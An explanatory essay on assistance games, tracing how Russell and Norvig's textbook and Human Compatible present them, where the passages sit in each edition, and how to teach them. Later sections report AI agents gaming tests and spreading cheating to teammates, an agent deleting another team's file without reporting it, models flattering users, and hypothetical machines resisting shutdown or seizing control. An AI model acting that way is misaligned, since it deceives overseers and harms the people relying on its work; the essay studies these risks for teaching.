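# Assistance games in the standard artificial intelligence textbook and in university teaching

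## The textbook, its companion book and the idea of an assistance game

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is an undergraduate textbook by Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google and education fellow at Stanford. It covers the whole field, from search and logic through probability to machine learning and robotics, and is widely regarded as the standard text. In the fourth edition (2020), Russell and Norvig tell students that the field has been setting up its problems wrongly. They argue that people should not build machines that pursue a fixed objective, because people can rarely write down completely what they want. Their alternative is the assistance game, in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it does not know. Russell had made the same case to general readers half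 a year earlier in *Human Compatible* (2019).

### Editions and readers

The four US editions appeared in 1995, 2003, 2009 and 2020, but the years cited for them vary, including in syllabi. Russell himself gives 2010 for the third edition. The fourth, which has 1,136 pages, came out on April 28, 2020, but the copyright year in the bookseller InformIT's listing, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is 2021. Pearson, the publisher, dates its US printing, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), to December 2021 with a 2022 copyright, and the Global edition, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), to July 2024. These are all the fourth edition, although the Global edition numbers its later chapters differently.

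Nobody appears to have announced a fifth edition. Pearson lists the fourth for both markets, with Russell and Norvig as the only authors. Norvig's homepage, which includes a Stanford course from 2025, also lists no edition after the fourth. The library record for Russell and Norvig's *Artificial intelligence* names nine other contributors, including Anca Dragan, a Berkeley researcher who had co-written the papers in which assistance games first appeared.

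The book is usually said to be used at 1,500 universities. Norvig writes "1,500+", and a speaker biography, Munk Debates' *Stuart Russell*, puts them in 135 countries. Earlier figures were lower. The second edition's blurb, as quoted in Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence*, gives over 600 universities in 60 countries, and the author's note in *Human Compatible* gives over 1,300 in 118. All these figures seem to come from the authors or their publishers, probably from a list the authors maintain on the book's website. The list's heading gave a total of 1,542 schools in September 2022 and 1,549 in December 2023.

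That heading covers schools that "have adopted" the book, which describes a department that assigned the second edition in 2004 and then dropped it as well as one that teaches from the fourth today. The number of schools also doesn't show how many students used the book. Russell's own course at Berkeley grew from 25 students in 1990 to over nine hundred by the time of *Human Compatible*. The list is decent evidence that the book is used nearly everywhere, but it is almost no evidence of which chapters anyone read.

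### Agents, utilities and equilibria

Assistance games are defined using a few terms from decision theory and game theory. An agent is anything that perceives and acts. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, counts people, robots, corporations and even thermostats as agents. Suppose Ruth, an agent, is picking up dinner for her roommate Colin and cannot reach him by phone. The shop has a hot curry and a mild one. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, here how much Colin enjoys the meal. If Colin likes hot food, the hot curry has a utility of 10 and the mild one 4. If he does not, the hot curry has a utility of 0 and the mild one 8.

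Ruth does not know which of these Colins she lives with, but from what little she has heard she puts the chance that he likes hot food at 70 percent. That is her prior, the set of probabilities she starts with before she sees anything more. Expected utility is the average value of an action's outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

- hot curry: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0
- mild curry: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2

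So Ruth buys the hot one, and three times in ten she brings home the wrong dinner through no fault of her own.

Now suppose Colin can act too. Before he leaves in the morning, he can put a bottle of chili sauce on the kitchen counter, where Ruth will see it, or keep it in the cupboard. He and Ruth are now playing a game, because each one's results depend on the other's choices. Suppose Colin puts the bottle out only when he wants hot food, and Ruth buys the hot curry if she sees it and the mild one if she doesn't. Neither can do better by changing plans while the other keeps to theirs, so their plans form an equilibrium. Colin now always gets the right dinner, and the average rises to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4.

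The game has other equilibria. The opposite code (bottle out means "no more chili, please") works equally well if both of them use it. In a bad equilibrium, Colin moves the bottle around for no reason, Ruth sensibly ignores it and buys the hot curry every time, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. This equilibrium is worth 7, the same as if the bottle did not exist. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and the difference matters whenever somebody says that a machine will "solve" a game of this kind.

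### From fixed objectives to assistance games

The standard model is Russell and Norvig's name for the usual way of building intelligent machines, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine picks the actions that best achieve it. A route planner gets a destination and a cost for each stretch of road, while a reinforcement learning system, which learns from experience, gets a reward function. Russell points out that the same pattern appears well outside AI, among control theorists who minimize cost functions and economists who maximize utility or welfare. In the dinner example, somebody has told the machine that hot curry is worth 10 and mild curry 4, so it will keep getting better at fetching hot curry regardless of what Colin likes. The value alignment problem is the problem of making the machine's objective match what people want. The textbook's third edition already contained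 a small example, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recall in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If a vacuum robot earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely.

In an assistance game, the machine is not given the objective. The simplest form has one person and one machine. Both score by the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The machine starts with a prior over what those preferences might be and revises it as the two interact. It can learn from requests, commands and demonstrations, which are all moves in the game. In a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell explains that the game gets its name because the machines are there to be of assistance to the humans. Ruth and Colin were already playing such a game, with Ruth in the machine's part. A formal version adds the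 states the world can be in, the actions open to each side and a rule for how the world changes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps this definition, with a human who knows the objective, a robot that does not, and a prior that both of them know.

Uncertainty about the objective changes little by itself, which is easy to miss when teaching the idea. In the first version of the dinner, Ruth's doubts didn't affect how she had to reason, because she could have replaced the two possible Colins with a single average Colin, who values the hot curry at 7 and the mild one at 5.2, and bought the same meal. Russell grants that, in general, if a machine can never learn more about the objective, its uncertainty averages out and leaves an ordinary problem with a definite objective. The averaging fails once more evidence can arrive. With the bottle on the counter, Ruth wants to do different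 things for the two Colins, so she can no longer reason from the average one. Russell therefore sees the flow of preference information from people to machines, while the machines are running, as the main difference between the standard model and the new one. He also treats the standard model as an extreme special case of the new one, suited to situations in which people can specify the objective completely and correctly.

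The assistance game grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone's behavior and infers which preferences would explain it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the example of making coffee to explain two flaws in that method as a route to value alignment. First, a robot that watches people in the morning will infer that they want coffee, but it should not try to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by giving the robot the objective of maximizing the person's reward. The more serious flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person performs the task as efficiently as possible, as if no one were watching. A person who wanted the robot to learn would instead explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is. In an assistance game, both are scored by the person's preferences, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason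 to learn, without either behavior being written into the objective.

Russell's larger hope is for machines that are provably beneficial, meaning that a theorem shows, under stated assumptions, that people are better off for having them. The central result so far is a little weaker. Russell writes that, under certain assumptions about the machine's prior, a robot that solves an assistance game has "nonnegative value to humans", which strictly means that they are no worse off. The assumptions matter because a machine whose prior gives zero probability to what a person really wants cannot learn it, however long it watches them.

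### How the idea reached the textbook

The first edition ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which by Russell's account pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions. Around the time of the third edition, many people had begun to ask whether superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but most of them were outside mainstream AI research. By 2013 Russell had decided that the question belonged in the mainstream and was possibly the most important one facing humanity. That November he tried out this view on an audience of mostly retired people at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He committed to it publicly in April 2014, in a *Huffington Post* article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

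The proposed remedy came after the worry. Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty* traces it to a winter evening in 2014, when Russell was on the Paris Metro on his way to a choir rehearsal, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It struck him that AI ought to support moments like that one. Nobody could write such a moment down as an objective, so the machine would have to stay unsure of what people want. The story may have become tidier in the retelling, but the date is plausible, because by the spring of 2015 Russell was saying in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) that the field's goal should be AI "provably aligned" with human values.

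The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2016) announced its launch at Berkeley, with Russell as its head, on August 29, 2016, the same year as the first paper on assistance games. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) described the center's focus as value alignment. Most of the center's funding came from an Open Philanthropy grant of $5,555,550 over five years. In *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), the foundation wrote that it made the grant partly because an academic center could help establish AI safety research as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about the topic.

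The 2016 paper, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, presented assistance games under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. The same four then wrote *The Off-Switch Game* (2016, published in conference proceedings in 2017) about the worry that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from turning it off. In the game, a robot has three choices: act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting a person approve or stop it. They proved that the robot does best by deferring if it is unsure whether the action would help or harm the person, and if the person reliably stops harmful actions and permits good ones. The second condition is demanding, and they went on to relax it.

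*Human Compatible* went on sale on October 8, 2019, as the center announced in *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019). Its last four chapters present the new approach, including three principles for designing beneficial machines. Russell wrote it for a general audience but hoped it would also convince specialists to rethink their fundamental assumptions. The fourth edition of the textbook, which includes assistance games, followed in April 2020.

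The idea went from a conference paper to the standard textbook in only four years, partly because Russell, one of the book's two authors, had co-invented it with one of the book's contributors. Its inclusion in the fourth edition is therefore good evidence of what Russell believed in 2020, but only weak evidence of what the rest of the field thought of it.

Two questions remain. The first is whether the formulation spread, so that instructors teach assistance games and researchers outside Russell's circle use them. The second is whether the safety framing spread with it, meaning the claim that uncertainty about objectives matters because capable machines with wrong objectives could escape human control. The answers could easily differ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented their work as relevant both to AI's long-term relationship to humanity and to short-term use in self-driving cars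 and personal assistants, and a robotics researcher can pursue the short-term use without considering the long term. A student can also finish *Human Compatible* worried about control without ever calculating an expected utility. The list of 1,549 schools cannot answer either question, because it shows at most adoption, which means that a course lists the book. Answering them requires evidence of coverage, that is, of whether the course teaches the relevant part.

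## Finding the material in the fourth edition

The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook has seven passages relevant to assistance games, spread across six chapters from the opening pages to the second-to-last chapter. No chapter or section title in the table of contents includes the words "assistance games", so an instructor has to know which pages to look for before checking whether a course covers the material.

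### The seven passages in order

Section and chapter numbers here are those of the US edition. Section 1.1.5, "Beneficial machines", takes about a page and has no mathematics. In it Russell and Norvig define the value alignment problem and call for machines that know they are unsure of the objective. They return to the subject in section 1.5, "Risks and Benefits of AI", which takes about three pages and discusses, among other things, the fear of losing control to machines more intelligent than people. Near the end of that section they give the closest thing in the book to a guide, pointing readers to chapter 16 for a result about off switches, chapter 18 for assistance games, chapter 22 for inverse reinforcement learning and chapter 27 for the main difficulties.

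Section 16.7, "Unknown Preferences", ends the chapter on one-off decisions. Its main example is a version of the off-switch game, with a robot called Robbie and a person called Harriet. The section before it covers the value of information, meaning how much it is worth to learn something before acting. This is good preparation for the game, because deferring to Harriet helps Robbie only if she knows something that Robbie doesn't.

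Assistance games themselves are the hardest to find. They are in section 18.2, "Non-Cooperative Game Theory", whose 21 pages are mostly about ordinary games. A student who knows them by their older name, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, might mistakenly look in section 18.3, "Cooperative Game Theory". In game theory, "non-cooperative" means only that the players choose separately, without binding agreements, so they may still want exactly the same thing. Russell and Norvig wrote this chapter, which is new in the fourth edition, with Michael Wooldridge, a specialist in multi-agent systems. The worked example of an assistance game is a small game about paperclips and staples.

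Section 22.6 covers inverse reinforcement learning and the related idea of apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a task from an expert's behavior, in three pages. A class that follows the book in order meets assistance games four chapters before inverse reinforcement learning, the method they grew out of. An instructor may want to point this out, since the contrast between watching a person and playing a game with one is central to assistance games.

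The seven pages of section 26.8, "Humans and Robots", cover robots that work around people and have to predict what those people will do and learn what they want. In section 1.1.5, Russell and Norvig single out human–robot interaction as an area where objectives are particularly hard to specify, but their guide omits chapter 26, so an instructor who relies on the guide will miss section 26.8.

The last passage is in section 27.3, "The Ethics of AI", which has 19 pages. Safety is only one of the subjects covered there, since Pearson also lists privacy, fairness and the future of work among the new topics in Russell and Norvig. In chapter 27 they raise two problems for their own proposal. The first is that people's preferences are hard to infer from their choices, because the mind that connects the two is very complicated. The second is that people may not have consistent preferences, either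 individually or as a group. A course that stops at chapter 18 teaches the proposal without covering these problems.

### Two sets of numbers

Of the five passages after chapter 1, only "Humans and Robots" has the same section number in both editions. The section and page numbers follow.

| Passage | US edition | Global edition | Length of section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial machines | 1.1.5, within pp. 1–5 | 1.1.5, within pp. 19–23 | about 1 page |
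| Risks and Benefits of AI | 1.5, pp. 31–34 | 1.5, pp. 49–52 | 3 pages |
| Unknown Preferences | 16.7, pp. 553–557 | 15.7, pp. 543–547 | 4 pages |
| Assistance games, in Non-Cooperative Game Theory | 18.2, pp. 605–626 | 17.2, pp. 595–616 | 21 pages |
| Apprenticeship and Inverse Reinforcement Learning | 22.6, pp. 812–815 | 23.6, pp. 863–866 | 3 pages |
| Humans and Robots | 26.8, pp. 961–968 | 26.8, pp. 968–975 | 7 pages |
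| Safety, in The Ethics of AI | 27.3, pp. 986–1005 | 28.3, pp. 1037–1056 | 19 pages |

The sections have the same length in both editions, so the publisher seems to have moved them whole. In the Global edition, Russell and Norvig's chapter on probabilistic programming moves from 15 to 18, which brings the three chapters on decision making forward by one. An extra chapter 20, on knowledge in learning, pushes the later chapters back by one. Chapters 5 and 6 trade places. Robotics and computer vision do too, which keeps "Humans and Robots" at 26.8 in both editions. Of the 28 chapters in the US edition, only 14 keep their numbers.

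Some of the resulting errors are obvious. The Global edition has no section 16.7, because its chapter 16 stops at 16.5, and the US edition has no section 15.7, because its chapter 15 stops at 15.4. Other wrong references lead to a real section on a different topic. Section 18.2, which covers assistance games in the US edition, is "Open-Universe Probability Models" in the Global edition. Section 17.2, which covers assistance games in the Global edition, is about algorithms for Markov decision processes (MDPs) in the US edition. MDPs are the usual way of modeling a series of decisions with uncertain results.

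The guide in section 1.5 has the same problem. An excerpt with the US numbers has been online since 2020, and a reader who follows it to chapters 16, 18, 22 and 27 in the Global edition will find four wrong topics, which are complex decisions, probabilistic programming, deep learning and computer vision. University teaching has the problem too. Braun's *Advanced Decision Making*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Lübeck in Germany, cites chapter 17.4 of the textbook for MDPs in which the agent cannot fully see the state of the world. That is correct for the third edition and the US fourth edition, but in the Global edition 17.4 is "Making Collective Decisions".

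Booksellers' pages add to the confusion by misnumbering chapters. InformIT's chapter list for Russell and Norvig leaves out computer vision, so philosophy and ethics appear as chapter 26, which is robotics in both printed editions. Pearson's US page has the same mistake. Pearson's Global page numbers the part headings as well as the chapters, so "Making Simple Decisions" is item 18 there but chapter 15 in print.

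Other printings of Russell and Norvig follow either the US or the Global chapter order. The 2022 Indian printing has chapters 5 and 6 in the Global order. The translator's preface to the Chinese version, *译者序*, describes chapter 28 as covering future directions, as in the US edition. A reading list is safest if it gives section titles and the ISBN, which is 9780134610993 for the US edition and 9781292401133 for the Global edition.

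### How much of the book this is

The Global edition of Russell and Norvig has 1,166 pages, of which about 1,055 are chapters and the rest mostly appendices, bibliography and index. "Unknown Preferences" takes up four pages, or about 0.4 percent. Counting every section in the table whole gives 58 pages, or 5.5 percent, but this is much too high because most of the game theory and ethics sections are about other things. Without those two sections, 18 pages remain. Adding back a few pages each for assistance games and safety gives about 25, a little over 2 percent of the book.

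According to the translator's preface, Russell and Norvig estimate that about 25 percent of the edition is new. That would be roughly 260 pages, so these passages make up at most a tenth of the new material. The German bookseller Lehmanns nevertheless carries a summary of the book that names "ways of keeping artificial intelligence under control" as the edition's specific focus, which would lead readers to expect far more than 25 pages on the subject.

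In section 1.5, Russell and Norvig call it "perhaps unfortunate" that nearly all AI research has followed the standard model, and they concede that "almost all of the technical material in this edition" does too. They claim only some early results for the new approach. Five years later, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, wrote in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings, and offered a method for larger ones.

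Russell and Norvig accept the standard model for tasks that come with an objective built in, such as chess or finding the shortest path, and many examples in the chapters on search and games are of that kind. The book's reliance on the model matters more in the chapters on reinforcement learning and robotics, where students learn powerful methods for pursuing a reward but get only a few pages on where the reward should come from.

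### What changed from the third edition

In the third edition (2009), Russell and Norvig discussed the risks of AI in section 26.3 (starting on page 1034), and used the last two pages of the final chapter to return to the question of what happens if AI succeeds. They estimated in the preface that each of the 27 chapters needed about a week of lectures. At that pace, a class working straight through would have reached the risks in week 26, and a one-semester course might never have reached them. Section 16.7 was about expert systems, and no section covered inverse reinforcement learning or robots among people.

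The earlier edition did discuss AI risk. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a 2011 forum post, quotes a passage from page 27 about "Friendly AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for AI designed from the start not to harm people. *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* describes a later section, 26.3, in more detail. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, which was pleased to see its work in the textbook. Section 26.3 gives a paragraph or two to each of its first five risks, which include lost jobs and lost accountability, and three and a half pages to the sixth, the end of the human race.

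Much of that space went to other people's views. Russell and Norvig quoted the mathematician I. J. Good on machines that design better machines, then reported what Yudkowsky "asserts" and what the researcher Steve Omohundro "hypothesizes". In section 1.5 of the fourth edition, they make the argument themselves and cite Yudkowsky and Omohundro in parentheses. The person who posted the new passages online in 2020 noticed this change of voice straight away.

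By 2020 Russell and Norvig had put the wrong objective at the center of their argument, but they had already warned in 2009 that it is hard to specify the right utility function, the rule by which a machine scores outcomes. Their example was a machine told to minimize human suffering, which would do best by killing everyone. At that time they ranked this problem as one of three sources of risk, and thought the most serious was a system whose learning leads it into unintended behavior.

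In 2009 Russell and Norvig described the challenge as designing checks and balances for AI systems that change over time. They presented this as part of Yudkowsky's view, although a commenter on the 2011 post doubted that he had meant anything like it. In the fourth edition they instead make their own proposal, which is to make the machine uncertain about the objective, and include some mathematics for it.

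### Three reading plans

An instructor with one lecture available can assign sections 1.1.5, 1.5 and 16.7, which total about eight pages. Students need to know only what expected utility is, and they learn the argument against fixed objectives and one exact result about deference. Braun did something similar in about fifteen slides adapted from a talk by Russell, then spent the rest of the lecture on MDPs with hidden states. One pair of diagrams contrasts the first three editions, where the machine is given the objective, with the fourth, where the objective is a latent variable, which the machine cannot observe and has to infer.

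The pairing works well because students who have learned to keep probabilities over a hidden state of the world can do the same for a person's hidden preferences. A single lecture risks leaving students with the result but not the conditions it depends on. Braun's slides state as theorems, without listing any assumptions, that the robot has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off and that it is provably beneficial. A lecturer using them should state the assumptions aloud. A lecture that covers only section 16.7 also leaves out the two-way game in which people teach and machines learn.

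A week of three lectures leaves time for that game. The first lecture can use the same eight pages, the second can use the parts of section 18.2 on equilibria and assistance games, and the third can cover section 22.6 and the safety material from 27.3. Students then see the full definition, the older method it improves on, and reasons to doubt that people have consistent preferences to learn. The reading is about 50 pages if the instructor assigns every section in full, and perhaps half that if the instructor assigns excerpts. The robotics material does not fit, and the week has to come late in the term because inverse reinforcement learning makes little sense to students who have not yet studied reinforcement learning.

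The third plan is to spread the passages through the term, teaching each one with its chapter. Students can then ask where each method's objective came from. Braun's slides have a good example for the weeks on machine learning. Image classification usually treats every mistake as equally bad, although labeling a person as a gorilla is far worse than most. A system that was unsure how bad each mistake was could classify the safe cases, answer "don't know" to the others and ask people for feedback.

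This plan is closest to how Russell and Norvig arranged the book, and it takes little extra time in a two-semester course. It is easily disrupted in a one-semester course, because fourteen weeks at a chapter a week cover only half the book, and the plan needs chapters 1, 16, 18, 22, 26 and 27. An instructor who skips multiagent decision making to save a week also drops assistance games, perhaps without noticing.

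## Presenting the case against fixed objectives

Sections 1.1.5 and 1.5 of the textbook together contain a complete argument against the standard model. Russell and Norvig first claim that people cannot fully write down what they want from a machine that works in the real world. They add that a machine with the wrong objective does more harm the more capable it is, and that nobody can simply reset a system once it is in use. They conclude that machines should pursue people's objectives while knowing that they don't know exactly what those are. These steps are worth teaching separately because the evidence for some is much better than for others.

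### Why written objectives are incomplete

The main example is a self-driving car. The objective "reach the destination safely" is less complete than it sounds, because every road carries some risk from other drivers or failing equipment, and a car that put safety strictly first would stay in the garage. The designer therefore has to decide how much risk is worth taking to save a minute, how far the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake to avoid shaking up the passenger.

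A lecturer can make the point on a blackboard with an invented calculation. Suppose a designer programs a car to minimize journey time plus risk, but forgets about comfort. Time, risk and discomfort are all measured in minutes, so a discomfort of 8 means the passenger would accept a journey eight minutes longer to avoid it.

| Plan | Journey time | Risk | Discomfort | Cost by the car's objective | Cost to the passenger |
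|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive smoothly | 30 | 2 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Brake late | 24 | 3 | 8 | 27 | 35 |
| Weave between lanes | 20 | 3 | 20 | 23 | 43 |

The car weaves between lanes because this plan best meets its objective, even though it is bad for the passenger. The designer can add comfort to the objective, but may then find that the car keeps the neighbors awake.

Examples like this show that writing a complete objective is hard, but they don't show that it is impossible. The argument only requires that designers will sometimes leave out something important without knowing what it is.

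A better reply is that developers now write few objectives by hand. They train language models on human writing and on people's ratings of the models' answers, so a model learns a good deal about comfort and neighbors that no designer listed. This narrows the gap between the objective and what people want but doesn't close it, because ratings and tests are still only proxies. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on agents built from six leading models. The tests described good work incompletely, and when Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of them cheated to satisfy the tests in the first round, before they had seen any teammate do it.

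### Capable machines and wrong objectives

The same table shows why capability matters. If the car could find only the smooth plan, the missing item would do no harm. Once it can also find the plan of braking late, the cost by its own objective falls from 32 to 27, while the passenger's cost rises from 32 to 35. With all three plans available, the two costs are 23 and 43, so better planning has made the result worse for the passenger. This wouldn't happen if the fastest plan were also the smoothest. Greater capability does harm here only because the objective leaves out something that conflicts with what it includes.

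Russell and Norvig make the point with chess, which seems the safest example because the rules supply the objective. A program able to reason about the world beyond the board might blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to rustle during the opponent's thinking time, or take over other computers to get more processing power. None of this would be a malfunction, since winning was the only objective it was given. Russell told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, in February 2020 that today's chess programs never think of bribing the referee because they are too stupid.

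Students who find this far-fetched may prefer a case from December 2026, when the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own safety tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent whose task was to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams share. The agent freed up the space, but it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The case is useful in class because the task is routine and students don't have to imagine a superintelligence.

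The tracker does not show that more intelligent models cheat more. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 percent. The figures are also rough. Faisal notes that the 4.1 percent rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The UK's AI Security Institute also found no clear trend with capability. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) concludes that how developers train a model matters a great deal, but warns that a more capable model's cheating could be harder to detect and do more damage.

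That warning is close to Russell and Norvig's premise, which concerns how bad the results are when the objective is wrong rather than how often it is wrong. If a lecturer uses the tracker to show that danger rises with intelligence, a student will soon object by pointing to the top of the table. These agents also received instructions in English, not a formula to maximize, so they are a less direct example of the standard model than the chess program is.

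Two critics of *Human Compatible* doubted its premise. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed the book for *Nature* in 2019, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed it in the *New York Times* the same month. Russell had imagined a machine that removes acid from the oceans and suffocates humanity in the process. Leslie struggled to see any intelligence in such a machine, and Mitchell argued that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense and social judgment.

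The best reply is that a machine can know what people value without acting on it. Russell defines a machine's intelligence by how well it achieves its own objectives, and that definition doesn't require it to adopt anyone else's. There is now some evidence for this from AISI, which found cases where a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took the action anyway. So common sense about the rules is not enough to make a machine follow them, although these offenses were much less serious than suffocating humanity.

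### When a reset comes too late

For most of the field's history, researchers ran their systems in a laboratory or a simulator, where they could easily fix a wrong objective by resetting the system, changing the objective and trying again. Russell and Norvig write that this approach no longer works once capable systems operate in the real world.

Companies often withdraw faulty software. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, a few days after releasing it. It is therefore too strong to say that a system with a faulty objective cannot be reset, but the reset comes after the harm, and only if somebody notices the fault and wants to fix it. King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, noticed his mistake very quickly, but he had already touched his food, his drink and his family.

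Russell uses social media to show how a fault can persist. A company tells an algorithm to maximize the chance that users click on what it shows them. The algorithm can do this by finding things they like, but it can also change the users so that their clicks are easier to predict, and people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Replacing the algorithm afterwards would not change the users back. The company may also not want to replace it, because it is making money, as Robert Wiblin points out in his interview with Russell for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* (2020).

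This example needs some care in class. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism, and potentially the end of NATO, among the consequences. Wiblin says only that the algorithms may have done a lot of damage and that nobody can be sure. The mechanism is plausible, and it illustrates the premise even if its real effects turn out to be small.

A newer difficulty is that agents in a team can learn to cheat from one another, and correcting one agent doesn't undo what the others have learned from it. Vaid found that 34 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had already rejected. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no cheat before.

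### Does the conclusion follow?

If all of this is true, incomplete objectives are dangerous in capable machines operating freely in the world, but it doesn't follow that the machines should be uncertain about their objectives. Builders could instead keep them to narrow tasks, penalize them for side effects or watch them closely.

Russell and Norvig also consider the more drastic response of stopping work on AI, which they introduce with what they call the gorilla problem. About seven million years ago, an ancestral primate gave rise to one line that led to gorillas and another that led to humans, and gorillas now have essentially no control over their future. Alan Turing warned in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. If success in AI leads to that outcome, Russell and Norvig write, perhaps people should give up AI along with its benefits.

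Gorillas did not design humans, but people do design AI systems, so a machine takeover would be a design failure. In 1960, after a checkers program had learned to beat its creator, the mathematician Norbert Wiener traced this kind of failure to the purpose put into the machine. He advised people to be quite sure that this purpose is the one they really want. Russell and Norvig instead propose giving the machine no definite purpose.

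The car example shows how this could help. Suppose the designer doesn't know how much passengers care about comfort, and tells the car that half of them mind discomfort as much as the table assumes and the other half don't mind it at all. The average cost is then 32 for driving smoothly, 31 for braking late and 33 for weaving, so a car that cannot ask will brake late. A car that can ask will weave for the passengers who don't mind, at a cost of 23, and drive smoothly for those who do, at a cost of 32. This lowers the average to 27.5, so asking is worthwhile if it annoys the passenger less than a 3.5-minute delay would.

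However, the car asks only because its designer thought of comfort. If people can't list everything they want, they probably can't list everything they might want either, so the designer may still leave out something that matters. *Human Compatible* proposes that the machine give some probability, however small, to every logically possible preference. That is much easier to state than to program. The conclusion is best taught as a promising design that the premises give good reasons for but do not prove.

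### What *Human Compatible* adds

The popular book gives the same argument at greater length and turns the conclusion into three principles. The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. The ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. Russell wrote these principles as guidance for people who design machines, not as rules to program into the machines.

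In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell explains the first principle by comparing it with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, one of which tells a robot to protect its own existence. Russell thinks that law is unnecessary, because a robot that works only for people will protect itself as long as that helps them. He also responds to a common worry about human autonomy by saying that people don't want to become helpless, so a good machine would sometimes refuse to tie somebody's shoelaces.

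The second principle separates the new model from the standard one and, in Russell's view, makes it safer. The third covers far more than a robot watching someone make coffee. People constantly infer purposes from behavior. When they see someone at a cash machine, for instance, they assume that the person is getting money out. If the person steps back and does it again with a camera crew nearby, they conclude instead that the person is an actor. Russell thinks machines could learn in the same way, and could get a general idea of human preferences from novels before they interact with any particular person.

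#### The replies to skeptics

Chapter 6 has 26 pages on reasons for not worrying about AI. Russell used to go through them in talks, but stopped when the list reached about 28 and was taking too much time. One reason is that people can always switch the machine off. Russell's usual answer is that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, which is the worry behind the off-switch game. Another is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. This is true, but calculators can only do arithmetic.

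A third common reason is that superhuman AI is impossible or centuries away. Russell compares researchers who believe this with a leading cancer scientist who announces that nobody will ever cure cancer. In the book, he also tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine" in a speech on September 11, 1933. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A story like this is a good reason to distrust confident denials, but it isn't evidence of how soon a particular breakthrough will come.

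Russell suspects that many skeptics are simply defending their own work. He may be right, but their motives don't make their arguments wrong, and students should learn to judge the two separately.

#### The problems Russell leaves open

Chapter 9, "Complications: Us", is about how people complicate the third principle. One problem is that they don't always do what they prefer. In the interview, Russell gives the example of climate change. Almost nobody wants an uninhabitable planet, yet people are helping to produce one, and a machine that inferred preferences directly from behavior would wrongly conclude that they want it. People also act within long plans that an observer can't see, and they leave a lot unsaid. Someone who sends a machine for coffee probably assumes that there is some nearby at a reasonable price. If there isn't, the machine should come back and check rather than walk a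 hundred miles.

Another problem, which Russell doesn't claim to have solved, is how a machine should handle the wishes of many people at once. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the chapter, giving each person a loyal machine would favor those who care least about others. Laws against antisocial machines would have loopholes, and a superintelligent machine would find them. A machine that served everyone equally might leave its owner to help people in Somalia, who need it more, so few customers would buy one.

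#### Reception and use in class

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Ian Sample of the *Guardian* called it the most important book on AI that year, and the *Financial Times* longlisted it for its business book award. Judea Pearl, a leading AI researcher, wrote in a blurb that it had converted him to Russell's concerns about control. Publishers choose their blurbs, but Pearl is the kind of specialist Russell hoped to convince. The most useful comment for an instructor came from James McConnachie in the *Times*, who found the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical parts too easy.

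A class without mathematics can avoid most of the difficult parts by reading sections 1.1.5 and 1.5 of the textbook, then chapters 1 and 7 of *Human Compatible*, which together have 25 pages and cover the problem and the principles. Chapter 6 works well for a debate if each student defends one of the skeptics' positions. Chapter 8, which has the games and theorems, can be left for later. Chapter 9 needs no mathematics, but a philosophy class will want something harder alongside it.

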